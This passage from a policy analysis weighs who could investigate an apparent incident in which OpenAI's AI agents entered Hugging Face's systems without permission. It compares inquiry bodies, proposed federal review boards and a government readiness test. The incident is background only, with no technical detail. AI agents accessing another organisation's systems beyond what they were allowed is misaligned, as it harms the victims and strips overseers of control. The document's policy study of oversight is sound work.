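California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, and Iowa's attorney general is leading a 15-state coalition seeking information about the intrusion, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

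| Inquiry | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Whatever companies agreed to provide | Government and industry members, whom Homeland Security could dismiss | None |
| METR at OpenAI | Most relevant transcripts and some staff, over six days | No fee, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact | None |
| Hawley's subcommittee | Requested logs, source code and communications | Free of OpenAI's control, but dependent on elections | Available through a Senate subpoena; Hawley began with a letter |
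| California attorney general | Can demand documents and answers | Free of OpenAI's control, but looking for violations of the law | Subpoena |

Bonta is in the strongest position to obtain documents, but he may not be the best person to find out what went wrong. Engineers who might face a lawsuit will say only what their lawyers allow, and a prosecutor may keep the evidence secret for years. Air accident investigators avoid much of this problem because they can issue subpoenas and the law keeps their reports out of damages suits.

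#### Two proposed boards

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, has proposed a similar arrangement for AI. His board would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses and investigate near misses but would not assign legal fault, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Fixed terms would make its members harder to dismiss than those of the old board, though a president might still claim the power to remove them.

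In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, proposed a different board inside CISA. Under their ROOT CAUSE Act, the board would need a majority vote to start an investigation and would have no enforcement power, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It could also examine attacks linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

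Markey's board looks better suited to an intrusion that nobody ordered, mainly because it could question an unwilling developer. But his bill focuses on attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face may not qualify as either. The CISA board's members might also not reach a majority vote to investigate a small intrusion. Congress could fix both problems by letting a board investigate any case in which a developer's agents entered another organisation's systems without permission.

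### A readiness test

The World Internet Conference also used public documents to assess its 24 countries on emergency response. It asked whether a plan covers AI, whether agencies have coordination arrangements, whether they have held an exercise and whether they have handled a real incident. It also looked for a review afterwards and evidence of recovery. About 40 percent of the countries placed in the top two of five tiers.

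These questions are a good start because outsiders can check the answers. But most of them can be satisfied by showing that something exists, even if it doesn't work. A government could get credit for a plan that covers AI even if the plan is one of Clarke's "fantasy documents". The test below adds a practical check to each question, with suggested time limits.

| Question on paper | Practical check | Fail if |
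|---|---|---|
| Does a plan cover AI? | Give a duty officer a report of an intrusion by AI agents with no known culprit | Nobody takes charge within an hour |
| Do coordination arrangements exist? | Call the contacts at three developers and three cloud companies at night, without warning | Nobody with authority to stop a test or isolate a machine answers within 15 minutes |
| Has the government held an exercise? | Split the evidence between a victim and a developer, and take away email halfway through | The teams don't connect their evidence within a day, or nobody repeats the steps that failed |
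| Has it handled a real incident? | Compare the time of the break-in with the time officials learned of it | Officials learned only because the developer chose to tell them |
| Did it review the incident? | Ask whether reviewers could demand the developer's records | The developer set the scope, or nobody checked the repairs |

On a generous reading of its plans and exercises, the United States could reach the second-highest tier. CISA's 2025 playbook covers AI and explains how agencies and companies should share information, and federal agencies have discussed faster attacks in an exercise. But in July, Hugging Face and OpenAI had to discover for themselves that they were investigating the same incident, and the people who conducted the most detailed outside review had no power to demand evidence.

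The World Internet Conference's questions on emergency response do not cover whether an agency has enough people to carry out its plan, so staffing would need a separate check. Three House Democrats have proposed a bill that would require a full assessment of the workforce CISA needs, similar to those the armed forces carry out, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026).

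A country could reach the top tier without holding an exercise if it had a plan that covers AI, a coordination arrangement, and one incident that it had handled and reviewed. Australia has rules for coordinating its agencies, and it handled and reviewed the Medicare breach, although nobody in its government had noticed the intrusion. If it added AI to its emergency plan, it could qualify for the top tier with that breach as its incident.
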